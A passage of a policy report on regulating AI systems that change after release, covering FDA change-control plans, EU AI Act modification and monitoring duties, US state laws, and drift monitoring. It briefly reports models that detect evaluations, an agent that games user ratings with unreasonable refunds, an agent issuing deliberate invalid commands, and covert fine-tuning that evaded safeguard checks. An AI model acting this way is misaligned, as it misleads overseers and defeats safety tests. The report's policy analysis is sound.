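The guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker can introduce the listed changes without a new application for each, but it must follow the plan exactly (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new submission.

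Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has already gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly clears). The test set contained no patients from the training data. The new version also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

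The overall targets stay fixed, so a version that falls below them fails however many versions came before it. The reference point for the subgroup comparison moves with each release, so any small losses that the test tolerates could add up over many updates, as in the calculation for Composer's 144 versions. A maker can avoid this by also comparing subgroups with the first version.

Few devices have a plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found one for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, as reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In 72% of cases, the researchers found all three recommended parts and a plan to notify users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The two studies probably drew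 up their lists differently, since 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 together.

Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Part of the explanation may simply be that some makers never intend to update their models and so have no use for a plan. But the rules can also discourage updates. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, write that the cost of new assessments in Europe often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. This is also bad for patients, because a fixed model gradually loses accuracy as populations and medical practice shift. One co-author works for the device maker Philips. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to write change control plans into EU device law, but as of late August 2026 the proposal was still in the legislative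 process.

### A hiring tool and four changes to it

CERRE applies the EU definition of substantial modification to a hypothetical case. A retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates against a competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor's assessment anticipated none of these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed.

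CERRE then describes four smaller changes, without giving a firm verdict on any of them.

In the first case, the retailer still uses the tool only for outside applicants, but now for every job it advertises. A new assessment looks due if the vendor's documents limit the purpose to entry-level jobs, since a profile written for shop assistants may not suit accountants. There is some doubt, though, because the tool is still used for recruitment. CERRE assumes that a move from one of the Act's listed high-risk uses to another is substantial, but finds the position ambiguous when a system expands within one listed use. The retailer also hasn't altered the software, so it could instead be using an unchanged system outside its instructions, which is a different kind of problem. If the vendor had originally described the purpose as "ranking applicants for jobs in retail companies", the purpose would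 not have changed.

The HR department could instead retrain the tool regularly on the latest twelve months of applications. If the vendor planned for this and set limits on the results, no new assessment should be necessary. Otherwise, this depends on how retraining changes the tool, and CERRE notes that performance may shift slightly across demographic groups. Suppose the tool originally shortlisted 30% of women and 32% of men, and after retraining shortlists 27% and 33%. The gap has grown from two points to six, but it is hard to say whether compliance is "affected", because the Act sets no numerical threshold. CERRE suggests asking whether fairness has changed *significantly*, a word that the definition does not contain. The retailer might not notice the shift unless it measured the two rates before and after retraining.

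The HR department might instead use settings the vendor provides to change how much each criterion counts and lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. This probably doesn't require a new assessment, because the vendor supplied the settings and so expected customers to use them. But the vendor may have tested only the default. Five criteria with weights that move in steps of 10% and add up to 100% allow 1,001 combinations, not counting changes to the cut-off score. A customer could, for example, give most of the weight to an unbroken work history and push down applicants who had taken time off to raise children. The vendor can address this fairly easily by testing the extremes and blocking settings outside the range it has tested.

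A new assessment is most likely to be due when the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one and the swap significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, so such a change clearly bears on compliance, even if the new model is better on average. It is uncertain what the vendor can plan for. An assessment might state that the vendor will move to newer models from time to time, but a regulator could not learn from this how those models will rank applicants. A convincing plan would have to name the tests that every replacement must pass. The vendor would also have to know about the swap, which it might not if its supplier changed the model without notice.

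The new assessment may be less demanding than it sounds, because under Article 43(2) the vendor of a hiring tool carries it out itself, without an outside body. The Commission can change this rule.

### When the customer becomes the provider

The retailer has more at stake in the first three variants than the cost of some tests. In the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer or other third party takes over the full legal duties of the provider (the developer) in any of three situations:

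- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original developer is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. A developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a developer might still owe assistance under a separate rule, which requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information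 and access they will provide. The Act also does not appear to require the party that modifies a system to tell the original developer, so the developer could go on monitoring its product without knowing that a customer had become legally responsible for a different version of it.

The third situation covers a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a general chatbot, even if it doesn't change the chatbot itself. CERRE considers less deliberate cases harder. HR staff might rank candidates by hand but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs, and some might then start asking it to compare applicants. An agent with broad access to a company's systems might begin to sort applicants as one step in a larger task, without being assigned that purpose. The rule presupposes a decision to change the system's purpose, and in these cases it is unclear whether anyone made one.

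Systems that learn from use raise a similar difficulty. In Wilf-Townsend's case, an insurance agent's everyday use taught a product to discriminate. Saying that the agent's employer "made" a substantial modification would be odd, since the software company designed the product to learn and the employer only used it. It would also let the software company shed its responsibilities just when its product went wrong. The wording of Article 25 is inconclusive, but the better reading is probably that the software company remains the provider and that learning beyond the assessed limits counts as the company's own unplanned change.

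### Modified general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, do not go through the conformity assessment for high-risk systems, so they have no assessed purpose to judge a change against. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. CERRE was still relying on the July 2025 version of the guidelines in June 2026. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes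 that the guidelines are not binding but show how regulators are likely to interpret the Act.

A computing-power threshold is easier to apply than a word like "significant", at least for a company that knows how much computing power the original model took. It also spares thousands of small firms that fine-tune models from taking on the duties of a model developer. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. SE-Agent's notes used no training, and Zweiger and colleagues' method and the other improvements already described suggest that capability can also rise with a small fraction of the original computing power. A modified model can therefore be much less safe, or more capable, than the one its developer tested and still fall far below the threshold.

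Frequent updates also complicate the calculation. If a company retrained a model every five hours, using 0.1% of the original computing power each time, its total would pass one third of the original after 334 rounds, or about 70 days. No single round would come close. Whether the company became the provider would depend on whether the rounds were counted together.

### How much a plan should allow

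Whether a change counts as planned depends on how the developer writes the plan. Suppose the hiring tool's vendor writes a plan that allows retraining on any suitable data as long as overall accuracy stays above 85%. At first the tool is 90% accurate for all applicants. After retraining, it is 92% accurate for the nine in ten applicants in the majority and 50% accurate for the rest. Overall accuracy is 87.8%, so the retraining satisfies the plan despite the drop for the minority.

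A plan can also be too narrow. If the vendor's plan allows retraining only on entry-level job applications submitted on the current form, adding one question to the form puts the next update outside the plan. The vendor must then reassess a trivial change or stop updating, and a model that isn't updated can become less accurate as applicants change. Freyer and colleagues add that makers of innovative medical AI often can't anticipate future changes. They welcome change control plans but argue that these cannot accommodate systems designed to keep learning without a fixed end point.

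The breadth of the first assessment, which CERRE describes as a strategic decision for the developer, also determines who bears the cost of compliance. A vendor that tests its tool for many kinds of job pays more at the start, but its customers can then adapt the tool without becoming providers. A vendor that tests it for only a few saves money, but any customer that adapts the tool for other jobs takes on the legal duties. Large retailers may be able to negotiate over this before they buy, but a small shop probably won't know to raise it.

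Outside review is the main check on an overly broad plan. In the US, an FDA reviewer reads a device maker's plan before authorising it, and Freyer and colleagues observe that the flexibility of these plans depends in practice on what the regulator will accept. In the EU, the vendor of a hiring tool writes the plan and also carries out the assessment that approves it. A national authority can object later, but by then the tool may have screened thousands of people. This seems a more serious weakness than the vague definition, because clearer wording would not give anyone outside the company a reason to read the plan before the tool went on sale.

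Even a carefully written plan can permit many small changes that together make a large one. CERRE proposes periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. It warns that these checks would add to the compliance burden, and it generally wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. Several of CERRE's members would benefit from that approach, but the concern is reasonable, given how many device makers already avoid updates. The checks need not add much work. A vendor that keeps its original test set and results can compare each new version against them and require the total change, not only the latest step, to stay within the plan. This works only for behaviour that the original tests measured, so it would miss something like Composer's deliberate invalid commands unless someone had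 thought to test for it.

The European Commission could settle many of these questions, and *Article 96* of the AI Act requires it to write guidelines on substantial modification. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a Commission notice from January, announced work on wide-ranging practical guidance during the year. The draft published on 19 May deals with which systems count as high-risk (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). CERRE was still waiting for the guidelines on modification in June, and they do not appear to have been published by early December. CERRE wants them to list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing guidance on medical software does.

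Vendors will have to make some of these judgements before the rules apply. The law that postponed the high-risk rules did not change the definition of substantial modification, but its recitals, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), explain a grace period for systems already on the market. A hiring tool that went on sale before the deadline can stay on the market without a conformity assessment as long as its design remains unchanged, but any later "significant change" to the design makes the full requirements apply. That phrase differs from "substantial modification", and the recital does not mention planned changes. A vendor with an older tool therefore has a reason to put off improvements, or to divide a large one into parts that each look insignificant.

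## Which duties fall on developers and which on deployers

Someone has to monitor a changing system between assessments, and most products involve at least two companies that could do it. Lawmakers have mostly given this job to the developer. The EU's AI Act also gives duties to organisations that use high-risk systems, but these do not apply yet. The main American laws on the most powerful models cover only the companies that build them.

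### Why developers are the usual choice

A long-standing principle in accident law assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. AI developers seem to fit because they know their models best, control them and can spread the cost of precautions over many customers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also treats large developers as a sensible starting point, since they generally have the money and skill to act. But each of these reasons weakens once other people can change the model.

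Developers know how they trained and tested a model but much less about how people use it. In Wilf-Townsend's insurance case, where a tool learned to discriminate from an insurance agent's everyday use, only that agent's clients were affected. The developer of the underlying model had no reason, and probably no right, to look at the offers those clients received.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use a humanoid robot to show that the right precautions depend on where a system is used. In a care home, the robot has to limit its force when it touches frail people, who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, and the best precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The car industry has a standard for analysing a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into.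 They have found this difficult even for an electric motor, because the analyst has to consider every way of fitting it, and a general-purpose model has far more uses than a motor. They add, though, that analysing safety in a particular setting requires knowledge of the design, which a care home or an insurance agency doesn't have.

Developers also have less control than it seems. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit what customers train it on and cut off those who break the rules. But Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used the training service OpenAI offers customers to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, evading the checks on their training data. In another, training on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened models' safeguards. In the insurance case, most of the control lay with the software company, which sold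 a product that would keep learning from its users.

The cost argument for making developers pay is that they can spread claims across many users. Suppose 10,000 insurance agencies use tools built on one model, and each has a 1% chance a year of facing a €1 million discrimination claim. The expected total is €100 million a year. A developer that paid these claims could add €10,000 a year to each agency's bill, whereas a small agency that paid its own might go bankrupt. However, the software company could spread the cost in the same way, and agencies can buy liability insurance. A flat charge also gives agencies little reason to be careful, since one that checks its offers every month pays as much as one that never does.

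All three premises are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer cannot monitor, correct or recall the copies. If the download is free, the developer also has no bill to add a charge to. Williams and colleagues observe that a company with its own copy of the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its changes than one that works through a developer's service. Moonshot AI published the model on which Cursor built Composer 2.5, but Cursor knows far more about what Composer does now. A duty on Moonshot to monitor Composer would be pointless. Moonshot's real opportunity to prevent harm came before publication, when it could still test how easily someone might remove the safeguards.

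### Duties on downstream developers

If much of the knowledge and control moves to the companies that modify models, there is a case for regulating them too. Williams and colleagues give three main reasons. A modification can undo the precautions that the law required of the original developer. If the law covered only original developers, a regulator that found a dangerous modification might have no power over the company responsible. A large developer could also exploit this gap by setting up a subsidiary to train a model on data that the parent is not allowed to use.

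Modifying a model is also cheap. The paper cites a study of ways to improve models after training. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Modifying a model costs so little that many people can do it, which also makes regulation difficult. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 in early 2025, and many seemed to be altered versions of others. A regulator could check only a tiny share of them. Regulation would burden small firms most, and many of them know too little about the original model to assess their own changes. Williams and colleagues also found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they suspect this is partly because harms are hard to trace to a modification.

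They therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on original developers, who would have to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. However, a developer responsible for its customers' changes might forbid all changes, or store customers' conversations for long periods to check for problems. Many such duties would also be impractical for open-weight models.

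For the longer term, the paper sketches a test for deciding which downstream developers to regulate. A company would be covered only if it modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had other reasons to believe the modification might create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing power. Covered companies would register with an authority and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

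For computing power, the paper suggests starting at perhaps 10% of the level at which a model comes under regulation. If that level were 10²⁵ operations, the figure at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the test would apply from 10²⁴. The European Commission's one-third test is looser, applying only from about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations even for a model trained with exactly 10²⁵.

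The proposal has a weakness in that it depends on what a company has reason to believe. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training on harmless coding exercises made models refuse fewer malware requests. A company that repeated the safety tests after such training would find the problem and might have to register, while one that never tested could honestly claim to know nothing. Lawmakers could remove the advantage of not testing by requiring anyone who retrains a regulated model to repeat a short set of the original developer's tests. Williams and colleagues already recommend that developers supply suitable tests, but only as voluntary guidance.

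The insurance tool would probably fall outside this regime, since the proposal mainly concerns severe risks. People harmed by the tool would have to rely on discrimination law or on the rules for high-risk systems.

### Liability for systems that keep learning

Another approach is to let companies take their own precautions and make one of them pay if something goes wrong. Wilf-Townsend asks which one should pay but doesn't choose. In an October 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint, a partner at the law firm Trilegal argues that deployers should, but would first require developers to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Once developers had done this, their liability would end "at the meter", as an electricity company's does, and deployers would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm regardless of their precautions. The column's example is a law firm whose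 model learns from every opinion the firm writes and becomes exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit.

Strict liability would help the person harmed, who would not have to work out which of several companies caused the problem. In the insurance case, a client could sue the agency. But the comparison with electricity is weak, because every household receives the same current and can hire an electrician to check the wiring, whereas the agency can't inspect the model's weights and didn't decide how the tool would learn. The rule would suit a law firm that trains a private copy on its own files much better than an agency that subscribes to someone else's product. The agency could demand a contract requiring the software company to reimburse it, but a small agency is unlikely to get those terms.

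The condition placed on developers is also demanding. Shao and colleagues tried to repair systems whose refusals had weakened, but none of the repairs fully restored a system's original level of safety. Without a more reliable repair method, a court would struggle to judge whether a developer had done enough.

The EU has moved in the opposite direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also remain liable for defects that arise later if they were caused by an update or something else under its control. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. The directive covers injury,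 damage to property and loss of data, so it could help a patient injured by diagnostic software that had drifted, but not someone who received a worse insurance offer because of their race.

### What EU law requires for high-risk systems

The AI Act divides duties between developers and deployers before any harm occurs. Its high-risk uses include AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. If the tool in Wilf-Townsend's case did this in the EU, four sets of duties would apply to the companies involved.

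The software company would count as the developer. If the tool continues to learn, Article 15(4) would require the company to design it to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, the tool might offer one ethnic group slightly worse terms, so fewer people in that group accept. If it learned from acceptances, it would treat them as poor prospects and offer them even worse terms. The company could limit this by offering standard terms to a small random sample of clients, whatever the tool recommended. The tool would then continue to receive evidence of how everybody responds to a fair offer.

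Article 72 requires the software company to keep monitoring the tool after sale. The company must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from customers, and use it to check that the tool still meets the high-risk requirements. The monitoring must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

The agency's duties as deployer would come under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it operates and pass relevant information to the developer. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform both the developer and the authorities.

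The agency monitors the system according to the developer's instructions, so if they mention only average accuracy, it could follow them faithfully and miss the discrimination. It might also lack data on clients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects. Since July 2026, however, the Act has allowed deployers to process such data exceptionally to detect and correct bias (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This permission does not require them to look for bias, and it has strict conditions. One condition forbids sharing the data with other parties, so the agency could report a gap between groups to the software company but could not send the records that would help explain it.

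Suspension can be expensive, and the Act does not specify how a deployer should keep working in the meantime. An agency with staff who can price policies by hand could stop using the tool the same day, but one that has replaced those staff would have to stop selling. That gives it a strong motive to decide that the evidence does not yet justify suspension.

Under Article 25(4), the software company and the developer of the underlying model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply. A promise to announce model changes in advance would fit naturally in this agreement. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, made breaches of this article punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

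Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from Article 25(4), but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the article therefore requires a company that publishes a general-purpose model's weights to have a written agreement with every maker of a high-risk system built on that model, including makers it does not know about. A standard licence might be enough, but the agreement must specify the help that a particular product needs, which is hard to do in a licence written for everyone.

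### When the EU duties start

Articles 15, 25 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to listed uses such as hiring and insurance, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI in regulated products. Recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late setup of national authorities.

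The date for Article 72 is less clear. The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in a later chapter, so it formally began to apply in August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists it as applicable since then for AI in certain regulated products. But it probably binds very few companies, if any, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. The grace period for systems already on the market also covers the monitoring duty, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells an insurance tool today could reasonably conclude that it has no monitoring duty under the Act yet.

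The Omnibus also removed the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission now only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. The stated aim, in Recital 41, is to let developers design monitoring that suits their organisation. A company that sells one simple tool may well benefit, but authorities will find it harder to compare two hiring tools if each vendor has chosen its own measures. A vendor that starts work before the guidance appears may also have to redo its plan.

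### General-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Since August 2025, developers of models that pose systemic risk have had to assess and reduce that risk, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce this since August 2026. Developers usually show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted as adequate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Developers that don't sign the Code must meet the same legal duties in some other way.

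Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, developers that sign it agree to gather information on a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects after release, and to use this to decide whether the risk is still acceptable. The suggested methods include user feedback, channels for reporting problems and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. If the developer builds its own products on the model, it also monitors the model there. For open-weight models, the suggestion of watching public forums and software repositories is more practical, though it will reveal only what people choose to post.

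The AI Office discussed this work with signatories on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the office explained how analysing real use can complement tests before release and help developers assess systemic risk. The European Commission says the taskforce exists to help signatories apply the Code consistently, and a discussion there cannot add duties to the Code. The German trade publication Digital Magazin therefore overstated the outcome when it reported that developers must now observe how people use their models. The discussion still shows what the regulator expects, and a signatory that ignored real use would now find that hard to defend.

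In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered how developers monitor models already on the market. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

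Commitment 8 of the Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Without this, a duty on "the developer" achieves little, because no particular person has to carry it out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how to interpret the commitment and includes a checklist. The people responsible also need adequate staff, money, information and computing power. In a company like Cursor, which can release a new version every five hours, a monitoring team without its own computing budget could quickly fall behind.

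These rules leave a gap between the original developer and the deployer. Suppose the company behind CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, had built it by lightly retraining another company's model. The original developer would monitor the model it released, but might see little of the retrained version. CodeBot's maker would fall below the one-third threshold, so the Act would not treat it as the provider of a general-purpose model. Coding assistance isn't a listed high-risk use, so Articles 26 and 72 wouldn't apply either. Nobody would have a duty under the Act to notice that CodeBot had begun to help with malware. This gap is a good reason to adopt at least the lightest of the duties Williams and colleagues discuss, such as a requirement to document changes.

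### California, New York and rules for deployers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place nearly identical duties on developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to apply from January 2027. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws use "deploy" to mean making a model available to a third party, so their deployment rules apply to the developer, and a hospital that uses a frontier model has no duties under either law.

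*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws section by section. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, review it every year and publish any material changes within 30 days. The framework must also state how the company decides when changes to a model require new disclosures. The company therefore defines a significant change itself, much as a vendor of hiring tools does under the AI Act, but here the public can read the definition.

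New York also requires large developers to register with the state's financial regulator and renew every two years. California has no register, but it protects employees who report safety concerns. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the New York law. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

Neither law would help with the insurance tool, which might be built on a smaller model and causes a different kind of harm. American rules for deployers come mostly from discrimination law. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring or promotion in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The employer is responsible even if a vendor's update caused the problem. The law doesn't spell out a duty to monitor, but an employer that never compares results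 between groups can't know whether it complies.

In New York City, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. That suits a tool that doesn't change after release, but one retrained every week would go through about 52 versions between annual audits, and the published result would describe only the version the auditor checked.

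### Systems used only by the company that built them

When a company uses its own AI internally, it is both developer and deployer, so no customer can complain about errors, demand a stable version or stop paying. Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems may deserve more scrutiny than public products, because companies often remove some of the safeguards and grant them wider permissions. An internal research assistant might edit the company's code or start training runs for the next model. It can also change every day, and an assessed system can split into several variants that nobody assesses separately.

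The EU rules are unclear about AI systems that developers use only internally. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a developer's own use. A system that automates research could arguably be either exempt or covered. The Code of Practice covers a model's whole life, including the time before release, but signatories produce their detailed reports on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives a general description of how the company manages risk.

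Laws in California and New York require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must also review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Regulators do not receive the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily throughout February. By March the system may be substantially different, but if the company judges each change to be minor, it does not have to disclose anything before the next quarterly summary.

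A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Its main sanction, a ban on deployment, would apply only when a model leaves the company. Officials would also need to know that a powerful internal model existed before they could ask for it.

Companies have reasonable objections to stricter rules. Reporting every internal experiment would slow research, including research on safety, and the reports would contain valuable secrets. Kwon and Casper accept both concerns but point to industries that handle them. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans to the FDA before they sell anything. Their analysis of legal texts from January 2026 doesn't document any company using these gaps to hide a change. Still, lawmakers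 could make the state laws easier to apply by defining internal use through permissions. The duties might begin, for example, when a system can alter the company's working software or start a training run without a person's approval. A company can check this in its own access settings, which it can't do for "extensive" use.

### Duties, bearers and start dates

In the table, "listed uses" are those the AI Act names as high-risk, such as hiring, and "products" are regulated goods that contain high-risk AI.

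| Duty | Who bears it | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor a high-risk system after sale (AI Act, Article 72) | Developer | EU law; probably no practical effect yet | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice probably 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
| Limit feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning (Article 15(4)) | Developer | EU law, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
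| Agree in writing on information and access (Article 25(4)) | Developer of the high-risk system and its suppliers | EU law, not yet applicable | Same as Article 15(4) |
| Monitor use, inform the developer and suspend use if there is a risk (Article 26) | Deployer | EU law, not yet applicable | Same as Article 15(4) |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk (Article 55) | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | EU law in force | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
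| Monitor such a model after release (Code of Practice, Measure 3.5) | Developers that sign the Code | Voluntary commitment | Code published in July 2025 |
| Pay for injury, property damage or data loss caused by defective software | Manufacturer | EU directive, applied through national law | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Publish a safety framework and report quarterly on internal use (SB 53) | Large frontier developer | California law in force | 1 January 2026 |
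| The same, and register with the state (RAISE Act) | Large frontier developer | New York law, not yet applicable | 1 January 2027 |
| Avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants | Employer | Illinois law in force | 1 January 2026 |
| Register and show that a modification is acceptably safe (Williams and colleagues) | Some downstream developers | Proposal | None |
| Pay for any harm from a continually learning model (Mint) | Deployer | Proposal | None |

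## How continuous monitoring works and what it can detect

The AI Act will require companies to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but it largely leaves them to decide what to measure. A hospital that counts how often its doctors overrule a diagnostic tool is monitoring that tool, and so is a developer that checks every night whether its model still refuses to write malware. Each would miss most of the problems the other would notice, because they measure different things and have access to different parts of the system.

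### Inputs, outputs, capabilities and internal structure

Inputs are often the easiest thing to monitor, and the deployer usually has the best view of them. If a hospital bought a tool that had been tested on adults' scans, tracking patients' ages would show when staff began using it on children, possibly before it made a serious mistake. But inputs can stay the same while the system changes, as they did when SE-Agent received the same malware instructions with and without its notes. Inputs also reveal little about motive. Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising what people do with its models, cannot definitively establish what users intend, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

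A company that runs the system can also log its outputs, but it often needs the deployer's help to learn what happened as a result. That information may arrive late or never. A retailer finds out after some months whether the people it hired are good at their jobs, but it never finds out how the applicants its tool rejected would have done. User ratings arrive sooner but can mislead. A manager who watched only the ratings of the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation would have mistaken its unreasonable refunds for an improvement.

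Monitoring capabilities requires repeated testing. Developers and specialist evaluators can test for dangerous capabilities, while most deployers can test only the tasks they know. Repeated tests miss anything nobody thought to include, and they can mislead if a model behaves differently when tested. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated.

Only an organisation with access to the weights can monitor a model's internal structure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares ordinary testing to a driving test, and structural monitoring to checking that the brakes are still connected to the wheels. If researchers had identified 50 features that together produce a network's refusals, a developer could check those 50 after every update instead of sampling from endless possible prompts, and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed.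 According to the Oxford essay, the tools for this are not ready, because current methods describe a fixed network and don't track how its parts change as it learns. Structural checks would also have to cover more than the weights. Checking only the weights would have found nothing wrong with SE-Agent, because its weights never changed.

### One monitoring cycle under the European standard

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes how to make such checks routine. ETSI is one of three European standards organisations that the EU officially recognises. Its announcement (ETSI, 2026) describes the standard as supporting the AI Act's duty to monitor products after sale, but the standard states that the Act does not mandate this method.

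One of its worked examples concerns an invented company whose model forecasts sales for an online shop. The main risk is that customers' habits change, so that the model, trained on old sales, orders too much of some products and too little of others. The cycle has five steps:

1. The company writes down a requirement, which is to detect and deal with significant changes in the data reaching the model. It also records where the requirement comes from, in this case the AI Act's article on risk management.
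2. It chooses a metric and a limit. Here the metric is the population stability index, a common measure of how far data have shifted, and the limit is 0.20.
3. It sets triggers. The check runs every day and whenever the company releases a new version of the model. The standard also provides for triggers that respond to events, such as a drop in performance or a security problem.
4. Software takes the measurement by comparing recent data with the training data, and keeps the result for a year as evidence.
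5. Software compares the result with the limit and updates the system's status. In the example the index reaches 0.27, having been above the limit for three days in a row. The status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain the model on recent data.

To calculate the index, the company divides the data into groups and finds each group's old and new share of the total. It multiplies each group's change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results. Suppose cheap products made up 75% of orders in the training data and now make up 50%, while expensive ones have risen from 25% to 50%. The index is (−0.25) × ln(0.50/0.75) + 0.25 × ln(0.50/0.25), or 0.10 + 0.17, which gives the example's 0.27.

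The index measures only the inputs, so it can't show whether the forecasts have become worse. To find out, the shop would have to compare each forecast with actual sales a week later, which is easy in retail and much harder in hiring. Retraining can introduce new problems, so the retrained model also needs checking. Its release triggers another assessment, but in this example that assessment would measure the same index again. Because the index depends on the shop's customers and the data the company uses for comparison, it would not reveal that the new model was bad at forecasting.

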